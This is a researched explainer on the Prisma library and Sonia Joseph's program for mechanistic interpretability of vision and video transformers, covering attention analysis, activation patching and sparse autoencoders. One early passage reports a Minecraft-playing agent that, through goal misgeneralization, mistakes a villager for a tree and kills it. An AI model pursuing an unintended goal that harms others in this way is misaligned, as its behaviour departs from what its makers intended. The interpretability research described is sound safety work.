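# Prisma and Sonia Joseph's program for mechanistic interpretability of vision models

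## Prisma's origins, the models it studies and the 2024 research agenda

Prisma is an open-source software library for mechanistic interpretability of neural networks that process images and video. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behavior by the internal computations that produce it. Sonia Joseph, a doctoral student at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, began the library in 2023 under the name ViT-Prisma. Researchers in the field have worked mostly on language models and built their tools for text. Prisma adapts those tools to vision transformers (ViTs), which apply the architecture of language models to images. A ViT cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes a string of words.

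Prisma's design comes from TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote for language models. It lets researchers record a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute for a given input) and change them during a run. Joseph built the equivalent for vision in Blake Richards's lab at Mila and in the community around MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. Praneet Suresh, Rob Graham and Yash Vadi were the core contributors in the first year, and others joined later. In *Open-Source Multimodal SAEs* (2025), Edward Stevinson describes working mainly on the engineering, including support for more models, and also using the library to study adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered to fool a model. The 2025 paper on the toolkit has ten authors, including Stevinson and Lorenz Hufe. Some of the ten are researchers at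 Fraunhofer HHI, a German research institute, and at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

Joseph joined FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, in 2024 as a visiting researcher on its video generation team. By May 2026, Joseph's website listed a position on FAIR's JEPA team and a continuing doctorate at McGill University and Mila. The JEPA team builds models that learn by predicting missing parts of images and video. Joseph's work at Meta led to the 2026 study of physics in video models with Garrido and colleagues.

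Joseph's interest in video predates the library's public launch. In 2023 she and three co-authors presented *Mining the Diamond Miner*, a workshop paper on the mechanisms of the Video PreTraining agent (VPT), a large open-source model that plays Minecraft from the images on the screen. A second group, which included Joseph and Richards, followed it up with *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024). They examined the agent while it crafted a diamond pickaxe, which takes three to ten minutes, though the agent's memory spans only six seconds. They found that it attends to the last four frames and a few key frames further back, and they suggest that this may help it stay on task despite its short memory. Their second finding is firmer because it rests on interventions in the game. When a villager in brown clothes stands still under green leaves, the agent mistakes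 the villager for a tree trunk and punches it to death. The researchers class this as goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal different from the one its makers intended.

### How a vision transformer processes an image

A picture 224 pixels on each side can be cut into 7 × 7 = 49 patches, each 32 pixels on a side. Each patch holds 32 × 32 pixels with three color values apiece, or 3,072 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called an embedding. The model adds a second vector that marks the patch's position, and the result is called a spatial token. The model also places an extra learned token, the CLS token (short for "class"), in front of the 49 spatial tokens, making a sequence of 50. The CLS token doesn't correspond to any part of the picture.

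The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. An attention layer moves information between tokens. It contains several heads, and each head computes a score for every pair of tokens, then converts the scores into weights that determine how much each token takes from every other. For this picture the weights of one head form a 50 × 50 grid. The other part, a small network called an MLP, works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. If *x* stands for the 50 vectors, one block computes

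*x* ← *x* + Attention(LayerNorm(*x*))

*x* ← *x* + MLP(LayerNorm(*x*))

where LayerNorm rescales the vectors to a standard size. The running sum *x* is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a researcher can ask what each layer contributed to it, and much of the toolkit depends on that.

After the last block, a classifier takes only the CLS token as input and produces 1,000 scores, called logits, one for each category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Information in the 49 spatial tokens can therefore affect the logits only if it has already reached the CLS token through attention.

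Patch size has no close counterpart in language models. With 16-pixel patches, the same picture yields 196 spatial tokens, and each head's grid grows from 2,500 entries to 38,809. Smaller patches make the model more accurate but require more compute. They also made the grids too large for Prisma's interactive attention viewer, so the project released a small model with 32-pixel patches whose heads people could inspect.

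Two other models, CLIP and DINO, come up constantly in this research. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image encoder (often a ViT) with a text encoder. Training moves the vector for each picture closer to the vector for its own caption and further from those for other pictures' captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector with those of candidate descriptions and picks the closest. DINO, from Meta, is a ViT trained on images without labels or captions. It learns to produce matching representations for different views of the same picture. A plain ViT, by contrast, learns from 1,000 category names. Joseph set out to study, among other questions, how far these differences in training shape what a researcher finds inside the models.

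### Where the analogy with language models fails

*Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024), posted on LessWrong on March 13, 2024, introduced the library and a research agenda written in collaboration with Nanda. The post compares vision interpretability to language interpretability seen "in a fun-house mirror". Both kinds of model are transformers, and many techniques, though not all, carry over with little change.

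Direction is the first trouble. In a language model each token can attend only to tokens before it, so information flows from left to right and an analyst can follow it. In a standard ViT every token attends to every other. There is no earlier or later, and it can be unclear which way information is moving. The output differs too. A language model predicts the next token at every position, which gives the analyst a prediction to examine at every position. A ViT makes a single prediction for the whole image, at the CLS token. (Some vision models do generate images token by token, but Joseph judged in early 2024 that few people used them.)

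The most fundamental difference between language and vision models may be that vision models lack a vocabulary. A language model has a fixed list of some 50,000 tokens, and an analyst can translate an internal vector into entries on that list. No such list exists for image patches. A yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", and nothing in the picture shows which. The 1,000 ImageNet categories can serve as a makeshift dictionary, but a poor one, because they leave out many of the things a patch may show.

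Vision models also differ in their training objectives, which include classification, caption matching, DINO's label-free training and filling in masked parts of an image. Joseph suspected that a structure found in one of these models might be missing from another, but left this as an open question.

### The agenda and its open problems

Concern about safety motivated the agenda. New systems such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Gemini were handling images and video, and Joseph argued that interpretability had to advance with them because artificial general intelligence would not be confined to text. The goals were shared software, a shared set of concepts, and a community modeled on the one around language models, where people would post rough early results. Prisma's roadmap described success loosely, as a "renaissance" of papers and repositories and a lively Discord server. A year later, *A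 Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) still found a substantial gap between researchers' understanding of language models and their understanding of multimodal ones.

Prisma started with ViTs because they resemble language models closely enough for existing interpretability methods to work. Diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise over many steps, would have needed new concepts first.

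Joseph sorted the open problems by difficulty. A beginner could browse Mindreader, a website that shows which images most strongly activate each neuron in a small version of CLIP, and look for related neurons in neighboring layers, such as one for legs and one for feet. Somewhat harder problems applied the existing tools to new models and data, such as studying how a video transformer represents time or what changes if every image patch has its own label. ImageNet gives one label per photograph, so in a photograph of a man eating a burrito, the patches showing his shirt and cutlery also count as "burrito". Graham had already used an automatic segmentation model to outline the separate objects.

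One of the harder problems was to finish tracing a circuit that Joseph had only begun to trace. Altering the output of one attention head changed a model's answer from tabby cat to Border collie on a single picture containing both animals. A circuit is the whole set of components and connections that produces a behavior, so finding it would require establishing which components supply that head's input, which use its output, and whether the head plays the same role in other photographs of cats and dogs. Joseph also proposed training linear probes, simple classifiers that test what information an activation holds, on a patch beside the dog that the model seemed to use as a scratchpad. Similar circuit work has since been done on video. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) traces how a video transformer represents whether an action succeeded or failed, information that its classification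 task may not require.

Another problem concerns induction heads, probably the best-known mechanism found in language models. If the sequence "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "A" and raises the probability of "B". This takes at least two layers, because a head in an earlier layer must first mark each token with the one before it. The definition doesn't carry over directly to vision models, whose inputs have no sequential order. They may have a similar mechanism for exploiting repetition or a different one altogether, and Joseph expected the answer to depend on the training objective.

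The agenda listed the movement of information from patches to the CLS token among its advanced problems. Only attention can move it there, so in principle researchers could trace the route head by head. In CLIP's upper layers, however, the spatial tokens also hold information about the whole image, and nobody had explained how or why. Register tokens, which are blank tokens added to a ViT's input, are part of the same problem. Darcet and colleagues had shown in 2023 that adding a few makes the model's attention maps much cleaner, which suggests that models without them had been using ordinary patches to store information. Joseph proposed removing a few registers to see what breaks, looking for heads that specialize in reading them, and testing what the registers contain.

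Joseph also wanted someone to test the common belief that CLIP is easier to interpret than a plain ViT. The reasoning is that captions carry more detail than category names. A model trained on the caption "The tabby cat sat on the window" should be more likely to represent the cat, the window and the relation between them separately than one trained on the label "tabby cat". The agenda called this an "unproven intuition" and suggested comparing the two models with the same tools. However, analysts can use CLIP's text encoder to name whatever they find inside the image encoder, so CLIP could look more interpretable merely because its parts are easier to label.

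### Was the work "crucial"?

The first serious objection came from a commenter on the post, who found it odd that Joseph had called work on other modalities crucial for safety. The commenter argued that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful "in any domain or for any task", and compared Joseph's position to insisting that research on building fusion plants must not be confined to the United States. Many countries will need fusion plants, but nobody can build one yet. The commenter accepted image models as one research bet among several but questioned their priority, asking why a method that solved the problem for language would be expected to fail for vision.

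This dispute extended well beyond Prisma. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate from December 2023, one participant argued that current work explained too little of models' performance to be close to useful, but granted that the young field might still become useful. Replying as soniajoseph_, Joseph wrote "I mostly agree" and added that the criticism might change how the project was presented.

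Another commenter offered a better defense, that some insights might be easier to find in image models and then apply to language models. One reason is that an image generator such as Stable Diffusion does impressive things with far fewer parameters than a comparably impressive language model, so there is less to explain and the step up from toy models is smaller. Image models can also have known right answers. For example, an autoencoder compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, so its ideal output is the original picture. No one knows what probabilities an ideal language model would assign to the next word, so analysts can judge only roughly whether a component of a language model is doing its job well.

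The commenter also suspected that language misleads researchers because it seems transparent. In this view, researchers look for circuits and features that match concepts people already have words for, and treat anything else as noise or a failure of method. Images come with fewer ready-made words, so researchers would have to learn sooner to handle useful concepts that have no names. Joseph went further, suggesting that language might be the special case, since people have already divided the world into words before a language model sees any of it. A model trained on other signals may divide the world into categories that no human language has words for. Joseph described these ideas as intuitions not yet stated formally.

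These are reasonable arguments for studying image models, but they fit Prisma less well. The commenter was explicitly talking about generative models and autoencoders. Prisma in 2024 handled mostly classifiers and CLIP, which are trained to match images to category names or captions, so the nameless concepts should be less prominent there. DINO would be a better test. The arguments also don't meet the critic's main demand, that a useful method do some specific thing better than existing methods, at least in a test bed. Another participant cited the explanation of in-context learning (a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt) as a success, but the critic doubted that it had been explained, and a third person admitted to still being confused about it.

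### Joseph's doubts after the move to Meta

After a summer working on vision models at MATS and a move to FAIR, Joseph wrote a second post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* (2024), for two audiences. Researchers at FAIR had deep experience with vision but were mostly unfamiliar with mechanistic interpretability, and LessWrong readers mostly had the opposite background. Joseph proposed combining circuit analysis, which can show that a component causes a behavior, with methods from vision-language model (VLM) research that name what the component represents.

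Names can come from the space that CLIP's images and captions share. TEXTSPAN, a method by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, records an attention head's outputs over many images, then picks, one at a time, a short list of text descriptions whose vectors account for most of the variation. It works only where a layer's directions line up with those of the final output, and Joseph's evidence suggested that in a 12-layer ViT this begins around layer 9. For models without a text encoder, such as DINO, Joseph suggested training a small adapter network to translate their vectors into CLIP's space, which takes little compute but brings in CLIP's biases.

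The alternative is to show a language model the images that most excite a neuron and ask for a caption. Joseph's collaborators had tried this for Mindreader with poor results. GPT-4o described the faces and bodies of birds when the active regions in the heatmaps were tree branches in the background. This failure may have been due to the choice of model, since a reader who gave the same image and prompt to Claude 3.5 got "tree branches and foliage".

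The more basic doubts concerned the units of analysis. Joseph was by then training sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. One feature in a small CLIP model responded to pictures of pie, but only an intervention could show whether it influenced the model's recognition of pie. The usual argument for SAEs is based on superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons, so that single neurons respond to unrelated things. Joseph was not convinced by this explanation. A neuron might instead represent different things at different strengths of activation, as with a CLIP neuron that earlier researchers had linked to Donald Trump at one level and to LGBTQ themes at another. Studies that look only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly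 would miss this and could credit SAEs with solving a problem that did not exist.

Joseph considered many claims about which layers are interpretable, and about how interpretability changes with a model's size, to be folklore. To replace it, Joseph announced a dataset of human labels that was being built with the data-labeling company Pareto. Researchers could use the labels to test automatic captions and compare neurons with SAE features.

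## Hooked vision transformers and the tools for tracing circuits

Tracing a circuit requires access to values that ordinary deep-learning software discards after use. Prisma's first version did little to help. In the release notes for version 0.1.0, available on *Vit-prisma*, Safety CLI's catalog page for the Python package, Joseph wrote that the library was about to change significantly. The rebuild produced HookedViT, which was designed as a vision analog of HookedTransformer, the central component of TransformerLens.

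A researcher starts with a pretrained model from timm, OpenCLIP or Hugging Face, which are public sources of model code and weights. They store the same architecture in different ways. For example, timm keeps an attention layer's query, key and value matrices in one block, while Hugging Face's standard ViT keeps them separate. HookedViT copies the weights into a common structure with standard names, so an analysis written for one model can run on another.

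The common structure has hooks, named points where a researcher can read or change an activation. When HookedViT first runs on an image, it saves the activations at these points in a cache. The researcher can then look up, for example, what head 4 in layer 11 produced at the CLS token. For a second run, the researcher can attach a function to a hook, and the model continues with the value the function returns. Returning zero removes a component's contribution (an ablation). Returning a value saved from another run is activation patching, and adding a chosen direction to the original value is steering.

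In March 2024, HookedViT supported timm's plain ViTs, a small version of CLIP, one video transformer and the project's own tiny models. By the 2025 paper on the toolkit, it covered more than 75 image and video models, including ViViT, a video classifier from Google, and V-JEPA, one of the JEPA team's video models. Video transformers cut their input into blocks of space and time, often called tubelets. If a clip has 16 frames of 224 × 224 pixels, and each block is 16 pixels on a side and two frames deep, the clip becomes 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 tokens. The same hooks work, but one head's attention grid has about 2.5 million entries, too many to inspect by eye.

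### Reading predictions from patches

The logit lens applies a model's final classifier to an intermediate activation. If *x* is a token's residual stream at some layer and *W* is the classifier's weight matrix, the lens computes

logits = *W* · LayerNorm(*x*)

which amounts to deleting every layer in between. Joseph, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, applied this to every patch of an image as if it were the CLS token, without retraining the classifier, and displayed each patch's top category as an emoji.

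In a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, the classifier labeled the patches showing the cat "cat" and those showing the toilet "toilet". This is surprising because training rewarded the model only for naming the whole image from the CLS token. One plausible reason is that the same weights process every token, so a patch token that gathers information mostly from its surroundings may end up in a form the classifier can use.

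Other pictures gave similar maps, with some odd labels. The center of a green apple was labeled "bagel", although ImageNet has a category for Granny Smith apples. Children playing with a lion were labeled "abaya", which Joseph thought might reflect an ethnic bias and the narrowness of a 1,000-category vocabulary. Joseph reported no score for how well the maps matched the objects' outlines. The evidence is firmer for CLIP. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt split its image representation by location and obtained better segmentations than earlier methods also not trained for the task.

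Joseph also followed the cat layer by layer. Just before block 9, the lens labeled it a dog, and the label changed to cat only before block 10. This change may come from an error in the lens rather than the model correcting itself. When a commenter was surprised by how badly the lens did in earlier layers, Joseph replied that the layers might not share a basis, meaning that the same direction could represent different things at different depths. The classifier was trained to read only the last layer's directions, so it could output "dog" for an earlier activation that already represented a cat. Joseph warned that the early readings might be misleading and suggested checking them with a tuned lens, which trains a separate translation for each layer.

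A related tool, direct logit attribution, measures how much each layer adds to a category's final score, or logit. Because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, the logit is also a sum, with one term per component, once the scaling in the last LayerNorm is fixed. In Joseph's example, the contributions began to separate tabby cat and collie from banana at the eighth layer. The method counts only a layer's direct contribution, so an early layer that affects the logit through later layers can score close to zero.

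### Replacing category names with pictures

Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) replaced the classifier with an image generator in *Decoding Vision Transformers*. They studied the 48-block CLIP encoder in Kandinsky 2.2, which can turn CLIP's image vectors back into pictures. An existing technique, Diffusion Lens, feeds intermediate activations straight to the generator. It worked on the residual stream, where pictures began to resemble the input around layer 30. For individual attention heads, it mostly produced pictures that looked alike and had little to do with the input.

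Their alternative, the Diffusion Steering Lens, isolates one head at a time. The researchers run the encoder once on the real image, giving the head's output *x*, and once on random noise, giving *x*\*. They then replace the head's output in the noise run with

*x*\* + α(*x* − *x*\*)

where α is 100, which greatly exaggerates whatever the real image contributed. Every later head and MLP keeps its value from the noise run, so none of them can respond to the change. The generator then turns the encoder's output into a picture of what that head contributes directly.

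They tested whether these pictures predict the effect of removing a head. Ablating heads whose pictures resembled the input generally changed the encoder's output more, though the relationship was weaker for Diffusion Lens. Some heads with close resemblances still had little effect, probably because other components compensated. In a second test, they pasted an object such as a flower over a photograph and had a vision-language model pick out the heads whose pictures showed it. Ablating those heads moved the output back toward the original photograph. The shift was larger than with randomly chosen heads and nearly as large as with heads that a search selected by their measured effect.

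These tests make the method more credible than the emoji maps, although Takatsuki and colleagues used only eight ImageNet images. The method only partly resolves the doubt about early layers. It removes the 1,000-category vocabulary but still shows only what a component contributes directly to the output, and the researchers acknowledge that early layers remain hard to visualize. It also needs a generator trained to decode the encoder's vectors, which most ViTs don't have, and both the generator and the exaggerated steering can introduce content of their own.

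### What attention maps show

Prisma's attention viewer displays a head's 50 × 50 attention grid next to the image. Joseph found geometric patterns in the first layer and named three heads after them. The Corner Head and Edges Head picked out the corners and edges of the image, and the Modulus Head followed its rows and columns. The model receives the patches as a flat list, in which vertical neighbors are seven places apart, so it had to learn the two-dimensional layout during training. Gandelsman and colleagues had already found heads in CLIP that specialize in colors, shapes and locations, and Joseph thought the new examples suggested that such specialization is common in ViTs. Kim, Kim and colleagues later found further evidence of specialization using a different method. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, they analyzed 6,600 sparse autoencoder features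 from all layers of ViTs and found some specific to curves and spatial positions.

A regular pattern doesn't establish what a head does, though. Joseph noticed that the raw attention scores were sometimes easier to interpret than the weights the model computes from them, but only the weights determine how much information moves. Heavy attention to a patch may also have little effect on the output. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared attention weights with a gradient-based estimate of each patch's importance in I-JEPA, an image model that predicts missing regions. The two rankings agreed modestly in one of four layers, and in the other three the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. Both measures are indirect, so the mismatch doesn't show which is wrong, but it is a good reason to follow up an attention map with an intervention.

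### The cat-dog switch

Activation patching is such an intervention. In its usual form, a researcher runs the model on a clean input and a corrupted one, then repeats the corrupted run with a single activation restored from the clean run. If *m* is some measure of the behavior, such as the difference between two logits, the share of it that the activation restores is

(*m*<sub>patched</sub> − *m*<sub>corrupted</sub>) / (*m*<sub>clean</sub> − *m*<sub>corrupted</sub>)

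For instance, if the difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the activation restores 3/5 of the behavior.

In the research agenda's example, patching only the CLS position of head 4 in layer 11 switched the model's prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. The head's attention pattern suggested that it was collecting information from image patches showing the cat's ears and face, and Joseph called it the "Cat-Dog Decider Head".

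This is causal evidence, unlike the emoji maps and attention patterns, but it comes from one picture. With both animals present, the scores for the two answers may already have been close, in which case a small change would be enough to switch the answer. Prisma numbers layers from zero, so in a standard 12-layer ViT this head is in the last layer, where little computation remains before the classifier. The experiment shows where the evidence for "cat" reached the CLS token in this picture, but not how earlier layers distinguished the cat from the dog.

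### Toy models and the search for induction heads

Looking for complete circuits is more realistic in small models. In 2024 the project released nine tiny ViTs, trained by Vadi and Suresh. Eight of them have one to four layers and 16-pixel patches, some with MLPs and some with only attention. According to the 2025 toolkit paper, those with MLPs classify 16% to 33% of ImageNet images correctly on the first guess, and the attention-only ones 11% to 17%. Chance would be 0.1%, so the models have learned something, but they are weak classifiers, and a circuit found in one may not exist in a model people use.

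The ninth model has three layers and uses 32-pixel patches, so its 50 × 50 attention grids are small enough to inspect. For one picture, a standard ViT with 12 layers of 12 heads has 360,000 attention entries with 32-pixel patches and about 5.6 million with 16-pixel patches. The project also released fifty training checkpoints from a three-layer model, so researchers can look for the point at which a mechanism appears. Suresh had found that reconstructing images from a model during training was a convenient way to spot such sudden changes.

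Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in text, were an obvious mechanism to look for. The library's early documentation, *ViT Prisma* (Joseph, 2023), gave an example of training a small ViT on a synthetic "InductionDataset". This doesn't seem to have led to a published result. The March 2024 agenda still listed induction heads in vision as an open question, and Joseph's publication list had no paper on them as of May 2026.

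### Why vision-language models forget facts

The most developed circuit-style study Joseph co-authored is about the language side of multimodal systems. Many vision-language models pass a ViT's output through a small adapter into an existing language model, called the backbone. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) asked why such a model may recognize a glacier in a photograph but fail to say which country it is in, even though the backbone can answer when given the glacier's name. Venhoff designed the methods and ran all the experiments, while Joseph gave feedback and contributed to the manuscript.

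They tested 14 models on 1,000 questions each and discarded every question for which the model had misidentified the subject of the picture. Eleven models did worse when given a picture of the subject than when given its name. LLaVA-MORE-8B fell from 41% to 23%, but some of the other drops were only two to four percentage points, so chance could account for part of them.

The proposed explanation is that the model faces a two-hop problem, in which it must first work out what the picture shows and then recall a fact about it. In language models, early MLPs do much of the recall, at the tokens that name the subject. If a vision-language model identifies the subject only in its middle layers, those early MLPs have already run.

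Three experiments support this:

- The researchers estimated each layer's influence by adding noise to the subject's tokens. Language models used early layers at the subject and later layers at the end of the prompt. Three LLaVA models, which lose a lot of accuracy on pictures, used only the later site. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lose little or none, used both.
- They copied early MLP outputs from each LLaVA model's original backbone into the LLaVA model, using 100 questions per pair that only the backbone had answered correctly. This recovered 35% of the lost answers on average, against 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions and 13% for a method that feeds the model's own later activations back into earlier layers.
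- Linear probes could identify the pictured object throughout Gemma and Qwen, but in the LLaVA models only from the middle-to-late layers onward.

The patching result is probably the strongest of the three, but the 35% somewhat overstates how well the method works. The researchers chose where to insert the outputs by estimating which position would most favor the backbone's answer, which was always correct on these questions. Random insertion still recovered nearly half as much. The probes have a different weakness. They used activations at the question's tokens, so low accuracy could mean that the model had already identified the object but that this information was still in the image tokens.

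Asking the models to reason in writing before answering also helped. The explanation predicts this, because the model then produces the subject's name as text. Pixtral-Large rose from 56% to 71%, close to its backbone's 72%. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by one point, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less structured responses.

A gap persists in newer models, though its cause is less clear. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of questions about photographs. The model answered 6% and 11% correctly from the photo, compared with 8% and 14% when the question named the subject. Most of the failures were therefore unrelated to vision. The photo scores also include pictures the model failed to recognize, which Venhoff and colleagues excluded, so the remaining gap may not come from late recognition.

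### Prisma among other toolkits

Prisma offers the same hook operations as TransformerLens, which the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes for models such as the GPT-2 family. Prisma adds image-specific tools and support for training sparse autoencoders. NNsight instead gives access to a model's original code, locally or on a remote server. Its developers therefore don't have to convert each architecture, but users have to work with each model's own names and layout.

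In 2024 Joseph called a unified framework for all modalities the "north star" and expected it to take a community effort. WorldModelLens, software that Challagundla and colleagues released in June 2026, moves toward that goal. It covers world models, including several that aren't transformers, which predict how an environment will change. Each model must implement four functions, such as encoding an observation and advancing the internal state, and declares any optional ones it has, such as predicting rewards. Researchers can then change an activation at one time step and see how the model's predicted future changes. HookedViT's hooks, which work on a single pass, don't provide this.

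The WorldModelLens paper argues that existing hook-and-cache tools assume a language model, but Prisma, which it doesn't cite, is a counterexample. The paper's only full demonstration is on I-JEPA, which is itself built from ViTs. V-JEPA, which Prisma supported in 2025, is still on the WorldModelLens roadmap. The developers describe WorldModelLens as alpha software. In their preliminary measurements, inactive hooks slowed I-JEPA by about 12%, and saving every activation made it 6.7 times slower.

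It is unclear how actively Prisma is maintained in late 2026. In April 2025, Safety CLI's *Vit-prisma* page still listed version 0.1.4, from March 10, 2024, as the latest packaged release. That version predates the 2025 autoencoders, and the toolkit paper directs readers to the GitHub repository instead.

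## The released sparse autoencoders and what they showed

More than 80 trained SAEs accompanied the 2025 toolkit paper, sparing other researchers the work of training their own. An SAE takes one token's activation *x*, here a vector of 768 numbers, and rewrites it as

*x* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) *n*<sub>j</sub> + *b* + ε(*x*)

Each *n*<sub>j</sub> is a feature, a direction of length one in the learned dictionary. The number *f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) is the feature's strength on this token, and it is zero for most features. The offset *b* is the same for every token, and ε(*x*) is the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct.

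A "vanilla" SAE computes a score for every feature and sets the negative scores to zero. If *x̂* is the reconstruction, meaning everything in the sum except the error, training minimizes

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> |*f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*)|

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows with total feature activity, which pushes the SAE to use few features. A larger λ gives a sparser but less accurate code. A Top-K SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* highest scores. The researcher therefore chooses its L0, the number of features active on a token, while a vanilla SAE's L0 results from training.

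Prisma can also train transcoders and crosscoders, which are related to SAEs. A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse code to predict a layer's output from its input, so it approximates what the layer computes. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers, which helps a researcher follow a feature through the model.

### Training and released weights

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) describe dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the activation's 768 dimensions, or 49,152 features. They trained the general-purpose SAEs for one epoch (one pass through the data) on ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.28 million training images. In a dictionary this large, some features stop activating and so receive no training signal. To counter this, the researchers used ghost gradients, an extra loss term that pushes these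 "dead" features toward reconstructing what the rest of the dictionary misses.

At least one released SAE had much more training than this. According to Hugging Face's *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint*, a Top-K SAE for the CLS token in layer 11 was trained on 110,178,304 images, or 86 passes through ImageNet-1k if they all came from that dataset. Longer training makes sense here because each image has 50 tokens but only one CLS token, so one pass gives 1.28 million examples instead of the roughly 64 million from using all tokens. The run took about five hours and left no dead features. With 64 features active, the SAE explains 84% of the variance in the activations.

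The released weights cover two image models. The CLIP model is an open reproduction with 32-pixel patches, not OpenAI's original. The main groups are:

- vanilla SAEs for CLIP trained on all tokens, some on the residual stream and some on MLP outputs
- vanilla SAEs for CLIP trained on spatial tokens only
- Top-K SAEs for CLIP trained on all tokens
- Top-K SAEs for CLIP trained on the CLS token only
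- SAEs for the twelve layers of DINO

The project also uploaded task-specific SAEs to Hugging Face, some trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and others on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The toolkit paper's conclusion mentions SAEs for video, but its table of weights lists only CLIP and DINO, and the project does not seem to have released any video SAEs since.

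### Why CLIP's codes are so dense

In the toolkit paper, Joseph's team reported roughly 500 or more active SAE features per patch in CLIP. SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, have 12 to 74 per token. Compared with a text SAE that has 20 active features per token, CLIP's has 500/20 = 25 times as many. In the steering paper, Joseph and colleagues give 300 to 700 for CLIP's spatial tokens and 20 to 50 for GPT-2, and say the difference is 3 to 14 times, but these ranges imply 300/50 = 6 to 700/20 = 35 times.

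The size of the activations can't explain the gap, since both models use 768 dimensions. Perhaps a patch holds more information than a word. A 32-pixel patch starts as 3,072 color values, while a GPT-2 token is one choice from a list of about 50,000. Joseph and colleagues also found that, from the first layer to the last, L0 is higher for patches near the center of the image, where photographers usually place their subject. Comparing CLIP models with different patch sizes would be a good test. If patches have a higher L0 because they hold more information, smaller patches should have a lower L0.

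*From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Joseph co-authored, complicates this explanation. It uses SAEs to study hallucination in transformers. As the researchers gave the models inputs with less and less structure, down to pure noise, the models activated more concepts, including coherent ones that had nothing to do with the input. The researchers could also predict hallucinations in a model's output from these activation patterns. A high L0 can therefore mean that a model is uncertain about its input, so a count of active features is not a reliable measure of information.

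Some of the density may come from the length of activation vectors. L0 varies widely among spatial tokens, which Joseph and colleagues connect to a few tokens with unusually long vectors. These may be patches that ViTs use as storage, a behavior that register tokens were meant to fix. In a vanilla SAE, a feature becomes active when its score passes a threshold. Lengthening a vector raises its positive scores in proportion, so a long vector can activate more features without representing more concepts.

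The choice of penalty matters at least as much. The steering paper's appendix gives results for vanilla SAEs trained on CLIP's MLP outputs with different values of λ:

| Layer | λ | L0, average over all tokens | L0, CLS token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 57 | 3 | 89% |
| 0 | 0.00001 | 598 | 36 | 99% |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 368 | 31 | 77% |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 1,841 | 1,285 | 98% |

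In layer 0, a tenfold change in λ moves the average L0 from within GPT-2's range to ten times that. These SAEs read MLP outputs, while the comparison with GPT-2 uses the residual stream, so the numbers can't be applied directly to that comparison, but they do show that CLIP has no single L0. A fair comparison would match the two models' SAEs on reconstruction quality or, better, on how much of each model's performance they preserve.

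Top-K SAEs make the same trade-off explicit. The ones trained on all of CLIP's tokens, with 64 active features per token, explain 68% to 83% of the variance in the residual stream, depending on the layer. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), from another group, describes eight SAEs for a larger CLIP model, trained with only 32 active features on each of its 257 tokens. Vision models can therefore have codes as sparse as GPT-2's, with some loss of accuracy. Kim and colleagues found no consensus on the right value of *k* for ViTs. They tried a range of settings and kept SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

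Counts per token are also easy to confuse with counts per image. The first SAE in the table has 2,863 active features per image, an average of about 57 for each of the 50 tokens, but this average doesn't make a patch equivalent to a word. The total for an image counts a "sky" feature twenty times if it is active on twenty patches, so it isn't the number of concepts in the image. Comparing an image with a passage of text would require a way to decide when they hold the same amount of content, and there isn't an agreed one.

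The CLS token's code is sparse in the early layers, much like a language model's, and becomes dense around layers 6 and 7. The token starts as the same learned vector for every image, so at first there is little for an SAE to describe. It becomes specific to an image only as attention brings in information from the patches, which probably explains the rise in L0. The exact layer is less certain, because in the SAEs trained on MLP outputs with the weaker penalty, the CLS token already had more than a thousand active features by layer 4.

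My reading of all this would be easier to check with a common test, which the field lacked in 2025. *ViSAEBench*

Gohil, Sheng and Feng (2026) trained 60 SAEs on the same ImageNet images, using activations from five ViTs of the same size, and scored them on seven measures. Most of the variation in scores came from which ViT the SAE was trained on. If ViTs of the same size differ this much, a comparison between CLIP and GPT-2 is weak evidence about vision and language in general, since those two also differ in data, training objective and SAE recipe.

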